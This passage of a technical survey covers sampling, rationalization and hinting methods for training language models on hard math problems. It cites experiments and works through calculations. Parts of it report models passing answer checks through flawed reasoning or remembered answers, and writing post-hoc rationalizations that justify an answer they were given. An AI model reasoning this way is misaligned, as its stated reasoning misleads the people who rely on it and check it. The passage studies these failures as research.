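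Liu and colleagues' results do not show whether this helps in training. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on about 5,000 problems sampled in this way, together with other data in which the model checks and revises its own answers. Adding the staged samples to the other data raised accuracy on the MATH500 test set from 75.4% to 76.0%, a gain of three problems out of 500, but lowered accuracy on two sets of harder competition problems. Fine-tuning on the staged samples alone gave 74.4% on MATH500, compared with 74.2% before any fine-tuning. None of the experiments compared the schedule with equal sampling.

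Staging alone can leave some skew. Tong and colleagues rebuilt two staged schemes, ToRA and MARIO, which cap the number of correct responses kept. Their version of ToRA covered 93.4% of MATH's training questions, but it averaged 5.0 responses per question at Level 1 and 3.8 at Level 5. DART's proportional dataset averaged 14 at Level 1 and 107 at Level 5.

### Choosing where to spend samples during self-training

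DART uses a model trained for mathematics to write examples that other models learn from, whereas a model in self-training has to produce its own correct responses to hard questions and may produce very few.

Xue, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *DAST*, adjusted the number of samples in every round of self-training with Llama-3.1-8B. They sorted the GSM8K and MATH questions into four levels by the share of correct samples, then multiplied the usual number of samples by a factor for each level:

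| Level | Share of samples correct | Factor |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 80% or more | 1 |
| Middle | 40% to 80% | 3 |
| Hard | above 0% and below 40% | 5 |
| Unsolved | 0% | 5 |

Drawing five times as many samples recovers some prompts but few of the hardest. If the usual number is 10 samples, raising it to 50 increases the chance of at least one survivor from 18% to 64% for a prompt with p = 0.02, but only to 5% for one with p = 0.001. Like Yuan and colleagues, they kept the original human solutions in every round.

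They found that a balanced mix of difficulty levels trained a better model than a mix with more hard questions, and suggest that too many hard examples may make the model worse at easy ones. But in Tong and colleagues' results, the proportional dataset beat the balanced one on average, by 0.2 to 1.4 points. The difference may come from the source of the responses, since a specialist's correct answers to hard questions are more likely to rest on sound reasoning than those of the weaker model being trained.

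Xue and colleagues also tried to make responses to hard questions longer by showing the model longer worked examples as it answered them. When each method was used alone, this helped less than extra sampling. They think the longer responses were often of low quality.

Another approach concentrates samples on problems at the edge of the model's ability and skips those it almost never solves. *HS-STaR* (2025) estimates difficulty by combining the model's accuracy on a problem with a reward score, then moves samples to the problems at that edge. Its estimate put problems in the correct one of three difficulty groups over 70% of the time, and the trained model's accuracy was only 0.4% lower than with an oracle measure of difficulty. It also beat a version that spread samples equally. This fits the cost table, since a sample at p = 0.3 yields fifteen times as many survivors as one at p = 0.02.

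Changing how the model samples can also raise the acceptance rate. *From Noise to Diversity* (2026) injects random embeddings, which are vectors like those that represent tokens, while Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct answers hard problems. With eight samples per problem, coverage rose from 23.75% to 49.68%. If acceptance rates follow a Beta distribution with a = 0.35, one of Levi's fitted values, ordinary sampling would need about 40 samples per problem to match that. Fine-tuning on the larger set of solutions gave accuracy 1.66 points higher than fine-tuning on the ordinary samples.

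### Balancing how often the model trains on each problem

In *AdaSTaR*, Koh, Oh and colleagues (2025) changed which prompts the model attempts and kept the number of samples for each at two. They had found that over ten rounds of STaR on a set of science questions, the model trained 10 to 13 times on easy questions and once or twice on hard ones. Across six datasets, 72.4% of the questions in the least-trained quarter were still in that quarter three rounds later.

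AdaSTaR queues all the questions, starting with those the model attempted longest ago, and breaks ties in favor of the question with the lowest share of correct samples at its last attempt. In each round, the model works through the queue until it has enough correct responses to fill a training batch. If the order depended instead on when the model last trained on a question, a weak model would keep retrying questions it cannot yet solve.

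This queue made training more even but lowered average accuracy across the six datasets from 75.9% to 68.3%. Most of that drop came from one dataset of cause-and-effect questions, where accuracy fell from 94.2% to 52.4%. Average accuracy on the other five fell by only 0.7 points.

Koh and colleagues attribute the drop to responses that reached the correct answer through flawed reasoning. They had GPT-4o check the reasoning in 100 surviving responses per method for each of four datasets, and it found 9% more flawed reasoning when the queue favoured hard questions. In one example, a mail carrier delivers 24 pieces of junk mail to a block of six houses. The response misread this as six blocks, divided 24 by 6, and still gave the correct answer of 4 per house. On the non-mathematical datasets, the method also showed the model the correct answer after a failed attempt, which may explain some of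 the extra flaws.

AdaSTaR addresses this by mixing in easier questions while the model is weak. After a round in which a fraction α of the model's answers were correct, it updates the records of only the first α² of the attempted questions, counting from the front of the queue. The rest keep their old records, so they come up again in the next round. At α = 0.5, 75% of the attempted questions return, and at α = 0.9, only 19% do. Harder questions are nearer the front, so the ones that return tend to be easier.

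With this rule, average accuracy rose to 77.8%, 1.9 points above the starting method. AdaSTaR also used 58.6% less training compute on average than the most accurate competing method on each dataset, partly because it stops sampling when the batch is full. Sorting by difficulty first and then by time since the last attempt gave only 71.4%, even with the mixing rule. That version kept returning to the hardest questions, much as unlimited resampling does.

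### Lucky passes

Drawing more samples can't raise the proportion of survivors with sound reasoning. Suppose 0.5% of responses to a hard prompt reach the correct answer through sound reasoning and 2% reach it through faulty reasoning. The acceptance rate is then 2.5%, and 0.5 ÷ 2.5 = 20% of survivors have sound reasoning, whatever the value of K.

| K | Chance of any survivor | Chance of a sound survivor | Average survivors | Of which sound |
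|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 18% | 4% | 0.2 | 0.04 |
| 100 | 92% | 39% | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| 600 | about 100% | 95% | 15 | 3 |

At K = 100, nearly all such prompts appear covered, but most have no sound example. For an easy prompt with the same 2% rate of lucky passes and an 88% rate of sound ones, 98% of the surviving samples are sound.

Equal sampling hides this problem because hard prompts supply little of the data. If one prompt in ten is hard in this way and the others are easy, about 2.5% of all survivors under equal sampling are lucky passes. Collecting 40 correct responses for every prompt raises that share to 10%, and four fifths of the lucky passes then come from the hard prompts.

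Measurements suggest that such rates are realistic. Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied a version of Qwen3-4B trained only on whether its final answers were correct, in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*. On 2024 problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), the share of problems with at least one correct answer kept rising as they drew more samples. The share with at least one sound solution was much lower and levelled off at around 64 samples. They also collected 32 questions that the model had answered correctly at least once in 32 attempts, but only through faulty reasoning. Rejection fine-tuning with K = 32 would count all 32 questions as covered.

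Blind guessing does not explain this, because AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999 and a random guess is right one time in a thousand. Mang and colleagues made the model answer without any reasoning and found the correct answer among its 64 most likely answers for 33% to 73% of problems, depending on the benchmark. They think the model remembers many answers from its earlier training. Its written solutions often gave the correct result with no derivation, which they call a miracle step. The correct answer was among the 64 for 83% of problems with miracle steps, compared with 63% of problems with other kinds of flawed solution.

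The choice of sampling model affects how many lucky passes pass the filter. Mang and colleagues gave the 32 questions to stronger models and found flawed reasoning in 4 of 29 correct answers from GPT-5, 8 of 27 from Gemini 2.5 Pro and 12 of 25 from o4-mini. *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) reports that general models had a much higher rate of flawed reasoning on AIME problems than models trained for mathematics, with more jumps in reasoning and logical errors. DART's gains came from responses that a mathematics model wrote, and the same targets might not produce those gains with a weaker model. Tong and colleagues did not check the reasoning in their data, so the share of lucky passes in it is unknown.

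### Checks that catch lucky passes, and their cost

The easiest protection is to use questions whose answers are hard to guess. Removing the answer choices from a multiple-choice question prevents most passes by random guessing, but a model can still pass by remembering the answer.

A proof checker such as Lean stops nearly all lucky passes, but someone has to translate each problem into its formal language. Most pipelines would instead need a judge that reads the reasoning. Suppose the judge passes 90% of sound responses and 20% of lucky ones. For the hard prompt above, the sound share of survivors rises from 20% to 53%, while the acceptance rate falls from 2.5% to 0.85%. A 95% chance of at least one survivor then takes 351 samples instead of 119. Adding a second judge with the same error rates but independent mistakes would raise the sound share to 84% and the number of samples to 617.

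Most of the added compute goes to sampling. If the answer check runs first, the judge reads only the responses with correct answers, about 9 of the 351. Judging them still takes a capable model, which makes its own mistakes. Koh and colleagues left judges of reasoning out of AdaSTaR because training one takes a lot of annotation and compute.

Mang and colleagues built a judge that scores solutions against a rubric written for each problem. They used it to set rewards in reinforcement learning rather than to filter data. Compared with training on final answers alone, the share of AIME problems with a sound solution in 1,024 attempts rose from 26.7% to 62.6%, and miracle steps fell by 71%. The method requires a rubric for every problem and computing time to run the judge.

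A limit on attempts also protects quality and saves compute. If a prompt with a numerical answer from 0 to 999 gets its first survivor after about 1,000 attempts, the model is doing no better than random guessing. A wrong reference answer is worse, because any response that passes must also be wrong. An engineer can estimate the rate of lucky passes by having a strong model or a person read a small sample of survivors. Once a prompt's acceptance rate falls to about that level, further samples from the same model will mostly add lucky passes.

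## Rationalization, or showing the model the answer

Extra sampling can recover a prompt only if the model sometimes reaches the right answer unaided. Rationalization removes this requirement by showing the model the correct answer and having it write reasoning that leads there. The model then trains on that reasoning as if it had never seen the answer. The hint needs no new labels because the pipeline already stores a reference answer for checking responses. One hinted response can replace hundreds of ordinary samples, but it may not be as good a training example.

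### STaR step by step

Zelikman and colleagues introduced rationalization in STaR. They start with a pretrained model, a large set of questions with answers but no worked solutions, and about ten worked examples that precede each question to show the expected style. Each round has six steps.

1. The current model writes reasoning, which they call a rationale, and an answer to every question. It makes one attempt per question, choosing the likeliest token at each step.
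2. The pipeline compares each answer with the reference answer and keeps the rationales that got it right.
3. For each question the model got wrong, the pipeline adds the correct answer to the prompt as a hint, and the model tries again.
4. The pipeline keeps a hinted rationale only if it ends in the correct answer.
5. It removes the hint, so that the training example pairs the original question with the new rationale.
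6. It fine-tunes a fresh copy of the pretrained model on both sets of rationales, and that copy starts the next round.

For multiple-choice questions, the hint is the word "CORRECT" next to the right option, and for addition it is the sum, placed before the working.

Prompt D in the first section's table asked for the sum of the digits of 2 to the power 20, which is 31. Suppose the first sample got 28 because the model worked out the power as 1,048,276. With 31 in the prompt, the model may redo the doubling and find the true value, 1,048,576. The training set then gains a correct solution to a problem that had none. But the model may instead change the last digit and write 1,048,279, whose digits also add up to 31. That number is odd, so it can't be a power of two, but the response still passes the check.

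### What the hint changes

Without a hint, the model draws a rationale r for question x from the distribution p(r | x). With the answer y in view, it draws from p(r | x, y). Bayes' rule connects the two:

p(r | x, y) = p(r | x) × p(y | x, r) ÷ p(y | x)

The denominator is the probability that the model reaches the correct answer unaided, which is the prompt's acceptance rate under an answer check. Suppose a model takes a poor approach to a problem 90% of the time and a good approach 10% of the time. The poor approach gives the right answer in 1% of cases, and the good approach in 50%. The acceptance rate is then 5.9%, and by the formula, 85% of the rationales that lead to the correct answer use the good approach.

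Survivors of rejection filtering follow exactly this distribution. A model that could sample from it directly would produce a survivor on every attempt, instead of one in 17. Adding the answer to a prompt only approximates this distribution, because nothing ensures that the model's output follows Bayes' rule. For example, a response like the one with 1,048,279 is very unlikely without the hint but may be common with it.

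Zelikman and colleagues describe rationalization as an off-policy estimate. The objective is the expected reward of the model's policy, which is how it chooses outputs without a hint, but the rationales are sampled with a hint. The standard correction multiplies each sample's weight by its probability without the hint, divided by its probability with it. STaR omits this correction. With it, a prompt's expected weight would fall back to about its acceptance rate p, so a prompt with p = 0.001 would again have almost no weight. Without it, a rationalized prompt counts as a full example. This is closer to the equal weighting of the log p objective, but the model may train on text that it would almost never write without the hint.

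Rationalization also fails on some prompts. *Training Chain-of-Thought via Latent-Variable Inference* (2023) interprets STaR as a biased form of expectation-maximisation that gives difficult examples too little weight when rationalization fails. Its alternative, TRICE, is less likely to ignore those examples and can also learn from incorrect rationales.

### Results with GPT-J

Zelikman and colleagues tested STaR on GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters. CommonsenseQA is a set of five-option questions about everyday knowledge.

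| Task | Accuracy without rationalization | Accuracy with rationalization | Training questions used without it | Training questions used with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 68.8% | 72.5% | 69.7% | 86.7% |
| GSM8K | 10.1% | 10.7% | 25.0% | 28.7% |

On CommonsenseQA, hinted rationales covered only 8.5% of the training questions. The share that the model solved without a hint also rose, from 69.7% to 78.2%, which accounted for half of the gain in coverage. Rationalization raised accuracy by 3.7 points when the fine-tuning prompts included worked examples, and by 9.0 points, from 60.9% to 69.9%, when they did not.

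The 0.6-point gain on GSM8K is about eight test questions, and the run with rationalization also lasted ten rounds longer. Hinted rationales made up 0.5% of the training set, or about 37 problems. GPT-J failed roughly 72% of the training problems unaided, and the hint led to a usable rationale for fewer than 1% of those.

Rationalization helped most clearly on addition. GPT-J's accuracy on two-digit sums rose from less than 1% to 32% after one round with rationalization. The model also improved on several lengths at once, though not equally, whereas without rationalization it learned longer sums only after shorter ones.

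The task's rigid format, which few other tasks share, probably helped. The model had to write out the addition column by column, and a mistake in the working usually led to a wrong final sum. Zelikman and colleagues note that mistakes led to wrong sums less reliably when the model could see the answer, but the check still rejected some bad working.

They also tried sampling at higher temperatures instead of giving hints. Temperatures of 0.5 and 0.7 consistently gave worse models than STaR without rationalization. On addition, the intermediate steps became meaningless and the model stopped improving. Tong and colleagues' success with a much higher temperature suggests that stronger models may not have this problem.

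### Where rationalization fails

A correct result is some evidence of correct reasoning when the model can't see the answer, but it is little evidence when the answer is in the prompt, because the model can copy it.

Zelikman and colleagues collected rationales from CommonsenseQA that reached the right answer with bad arguments. One question describes a singer who catches his foot on a wire and has "a small what?" The rationale says that the answer must be something that would cause the singer to stumble, then concludes that the answer is "stumble". Other rationales restate the question as the reason for the answer, or give no reason. These errors also occur without a hint, but a hint makes it easier for such responses to pass the filter.

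Multiple-choice questions add to the problem. Random guessing gets 20% of CommonsenseQA right, and simple rules such as picking the option closest in meaning to the question get about 30%. Zelikman and colleagues expected STaR to do worse on yes-or-no questions and left open how to filter out bad reasoning on them.

Weak models may not be able to use the hint. GPT-2, an older and smaller model, couldn't get started even on addition, because the first round needs a model that already performs above chance. GPT-J's results on GSM8K suggest that a model may be strong enough for one task but too weak for another.

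A model can also lose the ability to use hints. When Zelikman and colleagues left the worked examples out of the prompts after the first round, GPT-J gradually got worse at rationalizing. They tried to prevent this by including some hinted prompts in the training data, but the model learned that the hinted option was always right. When asked where Billy might have waited for his wife to arrive from France, it wrote that people wait for flights at airports, but answered "train station", the hinted option.

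### Does the model learn to justify instead of derive?

Reasoning is faithful if it reflects how the model reached its answer. *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025) defines post-hoc reasoning as steps built to justify a predetermined answer. Models can do this without a hint. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) uses the term for cases where the model has settled on an answer before writing any reasoning. A hinted rationale starts from a fixed answer by design. It can still contain a valid derivation, but training on many such rationales might teach a model to pick an answer first and then argue for it.

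Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested this directly in *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models*. They had Qwen3-8B attempt the same mathematics problems under two prompts, one that gave only the problem and one that added the correct answer and asked for reasoning that arrives at it. For each of the 935 problems that the model solved under both prompts, they kept one correct solution per prompt, then fine-tuned a copy of the model on each prompt's solutions. The table shows accuracy on new questions with no answer provided, averaged over three training runs.

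| Test | Trained on unaided solutions | Trained on answer-shown solutions |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 95.4% | 90.5% |
| MATH-500 | 95.1% | 78.9% |
| AIME 2024 and 2025 | 71.7% | 44.4% |
| MMLU (multiple choice) | 54.8% | 54.0% |
| GPQA-Diamond (multiple choice) | 37.6% | 40.2% |

The untrained model scored 95.2% on MATH-500, so training on its own unaided solutions changed almost nothing, while training on the answer-shown solutions made it much worse. The answer-shown solutions were shorter, but training on unaided solutions cut to the same length still gave 95.0%. The two multiple-choice differences are within the noise.

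Much of the damage came from solutions that stated the answer early. In the answer-shown set, 47% of solutions gave the final answer within the first fifth of the reasoning, compared with 27% of the unaided ones. Lee and colleagues trained one model on the early-answer solutions and another on the rest. The first scored 64.2% on MATH-500 and the second 86.2%. Models trained on unaided solutions to the same two groups of problems scored 94.0% and 94.8%. Deleting only the line where each early-answer solution first gave the answer raised the first score from 64.2% to 88.8%.

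The habit carried over to new problems. The model trained on solutions written with the answer shown gave its final answer early in 48.7% of its test responses, compared with 36.5% for the other model. It also failed to produce a readable answer on 7.4% of MATH-500 problems, compared with 0.4% for the other model. Lee and colleagues conclude that it had learned to write toward a known answer without learning how to find one itself.

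This comparison uses problems that the model could already solve without a hint. The other experiment is closer to STaR. It compared a model trained only on unaided correct solutions with one trained on those plus hinted solutions to the problems that had no correct unaided solution. For Qwen3-8B, the hinted solutions made up 45.8% of the second training set and lowered MATH-500 accuracy from 95.2% to 91.2%. For a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, they made up 27.6% and lowered accuracy from 92.2% to 90.7%.

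Qwen3-8B had almost no room to improve on MATH-500, so this experiment could show harm more easily than benefit. The distilled model is a fairer test because it scored only 79.6% before fine-tuning. Its loss of 1.5 points is small, about seven problems, and comes from just two training runs. GPT-J was much weaker than either model, and it gained 3.7 points on multiple-choice questions, where Lee and colleagues found no clear harm. The 2022 and 2026 results are therefore compatible.

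Rationalization may also worsen calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. *EpiCaR* (2026) describes STaR as putting accuracy first and often making calibration much worse. That description covers the whole loop, so it doesn't show how much of the harm comes from the hinted rationales.

### The wording of the request

The instruction given with the answer seems to matter more than the answer itself. Lee and colleagues kept the answer in the prompt and changed only the instruction. Telling the model to derive the solution from scratch and reveal the answer only at the end raised MATH-500 accuracy from 78.9% to 90.7%. Two other, more neutral instructions gave 93.7% and 94.3%, close to the 95.1% from unaided solutions.

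Telling the model to hide the answer may not be enough, however. Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Post-hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation*, studied reasoning written to fit complete responses to chat requests. They measured how much the visible response influenced each word of the reasoning. At every token, they compared the model's uncertainty about the next token (its entropy) with and without the response in view, then averaged the difference:

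dependence = average of (entropy without the response − entropy with it)

If seeing the response makes the next token of the reasoning much easier to predict, the response is steering the reasoning. On a normalised scale of this effect, a neutral prompt scored 47.5. An instruction not to reveal the answer until the end scored 52.5, although the reasoning shared slightly fewer words with the response. The suggested explanation is that the model has to keep track of the answer to avoid mentioning it, much as people told not to think of a white bear tend to think of one.

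Their alternative has the model first outline the steps without any values, such as "calculate the ratio" instead of "calculate 0.5", and then write the full reasoning from the outline. The model can see the response throughout, but the dependence score dropped to 33.3.

Peng and colleagues then fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on reasoning written in each of these ways for 100,000 chat requests. Accuracy on AIME 2025 fell from 70.0% to 33.3% with the neutral prompt, 35.0% with the instruction to hide the answer, and 40.0% with the outline. A version that used a teacher model trained to write outlines reached 44.2%. The visible response can't explain all of these drops because, as they point out, the training data contained little competition mathematics. The AIME comparison also has no model trained on reasoning written without the response. They did include one in a comparison on a smaller set, using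 a benchmark of open-ended chat requests, where ordinary reasoning scored 45.2 and the neutral prompt 44.0. Seeing the response therefore lowered the score only slightly on that kind of task.

The two sets of results conflict on whether it helps to ask for the answer at the end. Lee and colleagues also told the model to work the problem out from scratch, which gave it a task besides hiding the answer, and they used mathematics problems with short answers. Either difference could explain the conflict, and neither team tested the other's prompt.

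### The case for training on explanations

Zhou, Li and colleagues (2025), in *ExPO*, defend answer-conditioned training for problems the model almost never solves. They argue that a good training example should be one the model is fairly likely to write, because reinforcement learning has little effect on text the model would almost never produce. The example should also make the correct answer more probable than the model's usual reasoning does.

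An expert's solution has the second property but often lacks the first, while the model's own failed attempts have only the first. An explanation the model writes when shown the answer falls in between. In their tests with Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, such explanations were more probable under the model than expert solutions, and GPT-4o usually judged that they had more correct steps than the model's unaided reasoning.

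They also prove that, on average, explanations drawn from p(r | x, y) make the correct answer at least as likely as unaided reasoning does. In the earlier example with two approaches, the model reaches the answer 5.9% of the time unaided and 43% of the time when it starts from rationales drawn from p(r | x, y), because most of them use the good approach.

That proof is weaker support than it seems. It assumes that the hinted model samples exactly from p(r | x, y), which a prompt only approximates. The quantity it measures is also highest for a rationale that states the answer in its first line. Peng and colleagues treat a similar quantity, how much the reasoning helps predict the answer, as a warning sign that the answer has leaked into the reasoning.

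The training results are stronger evidence. Zhou and colleagues added a term to GRPO that raises the probability of one explanation per question, so the model can learn from a question even when all its sampled responses fail. They gave each trained model four attempts at every problem in the MATH test set. The model trained with explanations solved 23% of Level 5 problems at least once, compared with 2% for plain GRPO and 12% for GRPO combined with expert solutions. At Level 4, the figures were 76%, 39% and 65%. The untrained model solved only 9% of Level 5 problems in 128 attempts, so training did more than raise the probability of answers the model could already find.

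They also compared explanations with expert solutions as the preferred responses in direct preference optimisation. Explanations did better in seven of eight comparisons. The exception was a Llama model on MATH, which scored 53.6% with expert solutions and 50.2% with explanations in a run that regenerated the explanations during training.

These experiments are compatible with the harm that Lee and colleagues found, because the starting points and training methods differ. Zhou and colleagues used small models that failed most hard problems, so even a flawed explanation could teach them something. Their GRPO runs also kept scoring responses that the model wrote without seeing the answer. If a model learned to state an early guess and defend it, many of those responses would be wrong and earn no reward. Supervised fine-tuning on samples that pass the filter has no such correction within a round,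 though in STaR the model's unaided attempts in the next round provide a weak one.

That correction depends on rewarding unaided attempts. In *Don't Tell the Answer, Truly Guide the Reasoning During RL Rollouts* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2025), showing the model all or part of a solution during rewarded attempts made rewards rise sharply but left accuracy on MATH-500 flat.

An engineer can estimate the risk for a particular model before training it on rationalized data. Lee and colleagues measured how much more often each of eight models gave its final answer early when it could see the answer. The increase ranged from about zero to 27 points and had a correlation of 0.96 with the accuracy lost after training. One model with almost no increase lost 1.2 points on MATH-500, while another with an increase of 26 points lost 29.8. Eight models are too few to pin down the relationship, but the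 test needs only a small sample of hinted and unhinted responses. Zhou and colleagues suggest that if a model can't write better reasoning even when it knows the answer, the problem is probably too hard for it to learn through reinforcement learning.

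## Hints, partial solutions and repair of failed attempts

Rationalization gives the model the whole answer and leaves it to find the reasoning. Other remedies reveal less, such as the opening steps of a solution or a general strategy. Still others start from the failed attempt and try to correct it or keep its correct parts.

### Guided Self-Improvement

Ding, Xi and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Tail Narrowing in LLM Self-Improvement via Socratic-Guided Sampling*, first measured how much the missing prompts reduced performance. They fine-tuned four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on human-written solutions to GSM8K, then ran further rounds of self-training with different numbers of samples per question (K). With K at one or two, three of the four models ended up worse than after training on the human solutions alone. With larger K the models improved, mostly in the first round of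 self-training, and stopped improving after about the third.

They then repeated the runs, but whenever all K samples for a question failed, they added the human solution to that round's data, so every question had at least one correct response. Accuracy was higher at every K and for every model. The change prevented much of the decline at small K and made the plateau less pronounced at large K. However, the test doesn't isolate the effect of coverage. At K = 1 a weak model fails many questions, so the repaired dataset contains many human solutions, and some of the benefit may come from training on less of the model's own text.

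Human solutions are a limited fix because the model may learn little from text it would never write. Guided Self-Improvement therefore has the model write the missing solutions itself. It draws eight samples per question. If fewer than half are correct, it draws up to eight more with guidance, stopping once the question reaches half correct. Ding and colleagues tried four kinds of guidance, illustrated here with prompt D from the first section, which asks for the sum of the digits of 2 to the power 20.

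| Guidance | What the model sees besides the question | For prompt D |
|---|---|---|
| Answer | The reference answer | 31 |
| Full solution | The human solution | 1,024 × 1,024 = 1,048,576, and the digits add up to 31 |
| Feedback | Its failed attempt and a stronger model's comment on it | "Your value for the power is wrong; check the last doublings" |
| Partial solution | The opening steps of the human solution, with more steps after more failures | First 2 to the power 10 = 1,024, then its square |

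For feedback, Llama3-70B-Instruct read the human solution and the failed attempt, then analysed and corrected the error. The table below gives the results for Llama3-8B after four rounds. The held-in score is average accuracy on test questions from the three mathematics datasets used for training, and the held-out score is average accuracy on three other datasets. Brute force means drawing up to 64 or 128 extra unguided samples for the questions the model usually failed.

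| Method | Samples drawn | Coverage | Held-in | Held-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human solutions only | – | – | 37.27 | 38.68 |
| Self-training, K = 8 | 0.24 million | 68.6% | 36.87 | 39.09 |
| Brute force, K = 64 | 0.85 million | 86.4% | 38.16 | 38.30 |
| Brute force, K = 128 | 1.26 million | 88.7% | 37.55 | 39.32 |
| Answer | 0.31 million | 98.5% | 38.71 | 40.15 |
| Full solution | 0.29 million | 99.8% | 39.14 | 41.08 |
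| Feedback | 0.31 million | 97.3% | 39.34 | 41.12 |
| Partial solution | 0.32 million | 90.2% | 41.64 | 41.33 |

With Llama3, partial solutions produced the best model despite having the lowest coverage of the four kinds of guidance, and used about a quarter of the samples that brute force needed at K = 128. They had the lowest coverage with all four models, but the best held-in score with three of them. With the fourth, DeepSeekMath-7B, feedback did slightly better.

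Answer hints raised coverage to between 98% and 99.5% with Llama2, Mistral and DeepSeekMath, but the held-in scores were 0.1 to 0.3 points below those of brute force at K = 64, which covered only 77% to 92% of the questions. Coverage alone is therefore a poor guide to how much a remedy will help, because a prompt counts as recovered whether its surviving sample is a sound derivation or a justification of an answer the model was given.

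Ding and colleagues found support for this reading when they compared the number of steps in the model's solutions with the number in the human ones. The model skipped steps more often when it was shown the full solution, and solutions with skipped steps are poor training examples even when the result is right. They credit the success of partial solutions to the variety of starting points, which leads to varied reasoning. Another possible reason is that the model has to finish the problem itself, so a solution survives only if the model could complete it.

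The size of the gains is somewhat uncertain. When K rose from 64 to 128, Llama3's score on MATH fell from 14.4% to 9.7% and DeepSeekMath's from 33.1% to 25.8%, although coverage rose in both cases. Extra lucky passes or ordinary variation between training runs could explain the drops. If the cause was variation, a two-point lead for one model means little, and the lead's recurrence across models is better evidence. On MATH, with partial solutions, Llama3 scored less than a point above the model trained only on human solutions. Most of its gain came on GSM8K and on AQuA, whose test set has only 254 questions.

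Weak models again gained little from seeing only the answer. In a test with two other models, answer hints raised the held-in score over plain self-training by 0.6 points for a model with 1.3 billion parameters and by 3.3 points for one with 13 billion. Partial solutions raised it by 3.4 and 5.2 points, respectively. A small model may not be able to work back from an answer, but it can continue from a partial solution.

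### Hints for all-failed groups

In reinforcement learning, a hint can turn an all-failed group into a mixed one, which GRPO can learn from. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, a group of G attempts is mixed with probability

1 − (1 − p)^G − p^G

With G = 8 samples per prompt and a success rate of p = 0.01, the probability that a group contains both correct and incorrect samples is 7.7%. A hint that raises p to 0.3 increases this probability to 94%, but one that raises p to 0.98 gives only 15%, because about 85% of groups are then all correct. The probability is highest when the hint makes the model succeed half the time.

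The model has to work without hints after training, so a mixed group is useful only if what the model learns from it carries over to the original prompt. Most recent work on hints concerns this transfer.

### How HiLL chooses a hint

Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning*, train two models together, one that solves problems and one that writes hints. Their method, HiLL, goes through these steps for each batch of prompts:

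1. The solver makes eight attempts at every prompt, without hints. Prompts with at least one success go straight to ordinary GRPO.
2. For each all-failed prompt, the hint writer reads the question, one of the failed attempts and a reference solution, and writes four hints.
3. Any hint that gives away the final answer or a key intermediate result gets a fixed penalty and goes no further.
4. The solver makes eight new attempts with each remaining hint, up to 32 in all.
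5. Each hint gets a score for how likely it is to produce a mixed group and how well its benefit should transfer to the unhinted prompt.
6. The group with the best-scoring hint replaces the failed group, and the solver trains on it.
7. The hint writer trains too, with the four scores as its rewards.

The transfer part of the score depends on hint reliance. For a correct response that the solver wrote with the hint, hint reliance is the response's log-probability with the hint minus its log-probability without it. A value near zero means that the solver was about as likely to write the response without the hint.

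Averaged over all correct hinted responses, reliance splits exactly into two parts. Write p for the success rate without the hint and q for the rate with it. Then

average reliance = log(q ÷ p) + D

D measures how much the hint changes which correct responses the solver writes, and it is never negative. If p = 0.01 and q = 0.5, the first part is log 50, or 3.9. A reliance of 3.9 would mean that the hint only made the solver's usual correct solutions more frequent. A reliance of 8 would mean that the hinted solutions are mostly of a kind the solver rarely writes even when it succeeds alone. Because D can't be negative, it also follows that

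p ≥ q × e^(−average reliance)

Xia and colleagues read this as a guarantee of transfer, in that low reliance implies a high success rate without the hint. But the inequality describes the solver before it trains on the hinted responses, and doesn't directly show how much that training will help. It also implies that reliance can't be low for a hint that works on a hard prompt, since reliance is at least log(q ÷ p), which is large when q is much larger than p.

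In practice they divide each response's reliance by its length in tokens, call the average r (counting a negative value as zero), and use the score

chance of a mixed group × e^(−r ÷ 0.3)

Dividing total reliance by length weakens the link to the inequality. For a response of 1,000 tokens, a total reliance of 3.9 hardly changes the score. Cutting the score by 28% requires r = 0.1, a total reliance of 100, at which the inequality gives no useful guarantee. The transfer factor is better understood as a rule of thumb that penalises hints that supply work the solver should do.

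Training with the factor generally changed the hints noticeably. In one problem, the solver must find the path traced by the intersection of two moving lines. A hint writer trained with the factor suggested, in 18 words, describing the intersection with a parameter and then eliminating it. One trained without the factor used 108 words to set up coordinates and specify which equations to write. The solver succeeded 13% of the time with the first hint and 38% with the second. Without the factor, the solver's reliance on hints also rose steadily during training.

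The table shows accuracy averaged over six mathematics benchmarks, with no hints at test time.

| Solver | GRPO | HiLL without the transfer factor | HiLL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 21.9% | 23.7% | 24.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 41.1% | 42.7% | 44.2% |

Hints of either kind gave most of the gain for Llama and about half of it for Qwen. The scores come from whichever checkpoint did best on the benchmarks themselves, which slightly inflates every method's results. Another team reran HiLL on three other models, chose checkpoints using a separate validation set, and found smaller gains over GRPO of 0.4, 0.7 and 1.9 points.

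Each HiLL training step also took about 3.8 times as long as a GRPO step for Llama and 2.6 times as long for Qwen, which has fewer prompts on which every attempt fails.

### Self-hinting

The solver can also write its own hints. In SAGE, the method from *Self-Hinting Language Models Enhance Reinforcement Learning* (Liao, Dong and colleagues, 2026), the model condenses a reference solution into a short plan, then attempts the problem with the plan in view. The hints have three levels, each revealing more than the last. When every attempt in a group fails, the model tries the levels in order and stops as soon as one attempt succeeds.

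Liao and colleagues counted the training prompts for which the model never produced a correct response during training. SAGE's count includes successes the model reached with a hint.

| Model | Never solved, GRPO | Never solved, SAGE | Gain in accuracy over GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 40.2% | 30.0% | 2.0 points |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 10.3% | 8.2% | 1.2 points |
| Qwen3-4B | 1.3% | 1.0% | 1.3 points |

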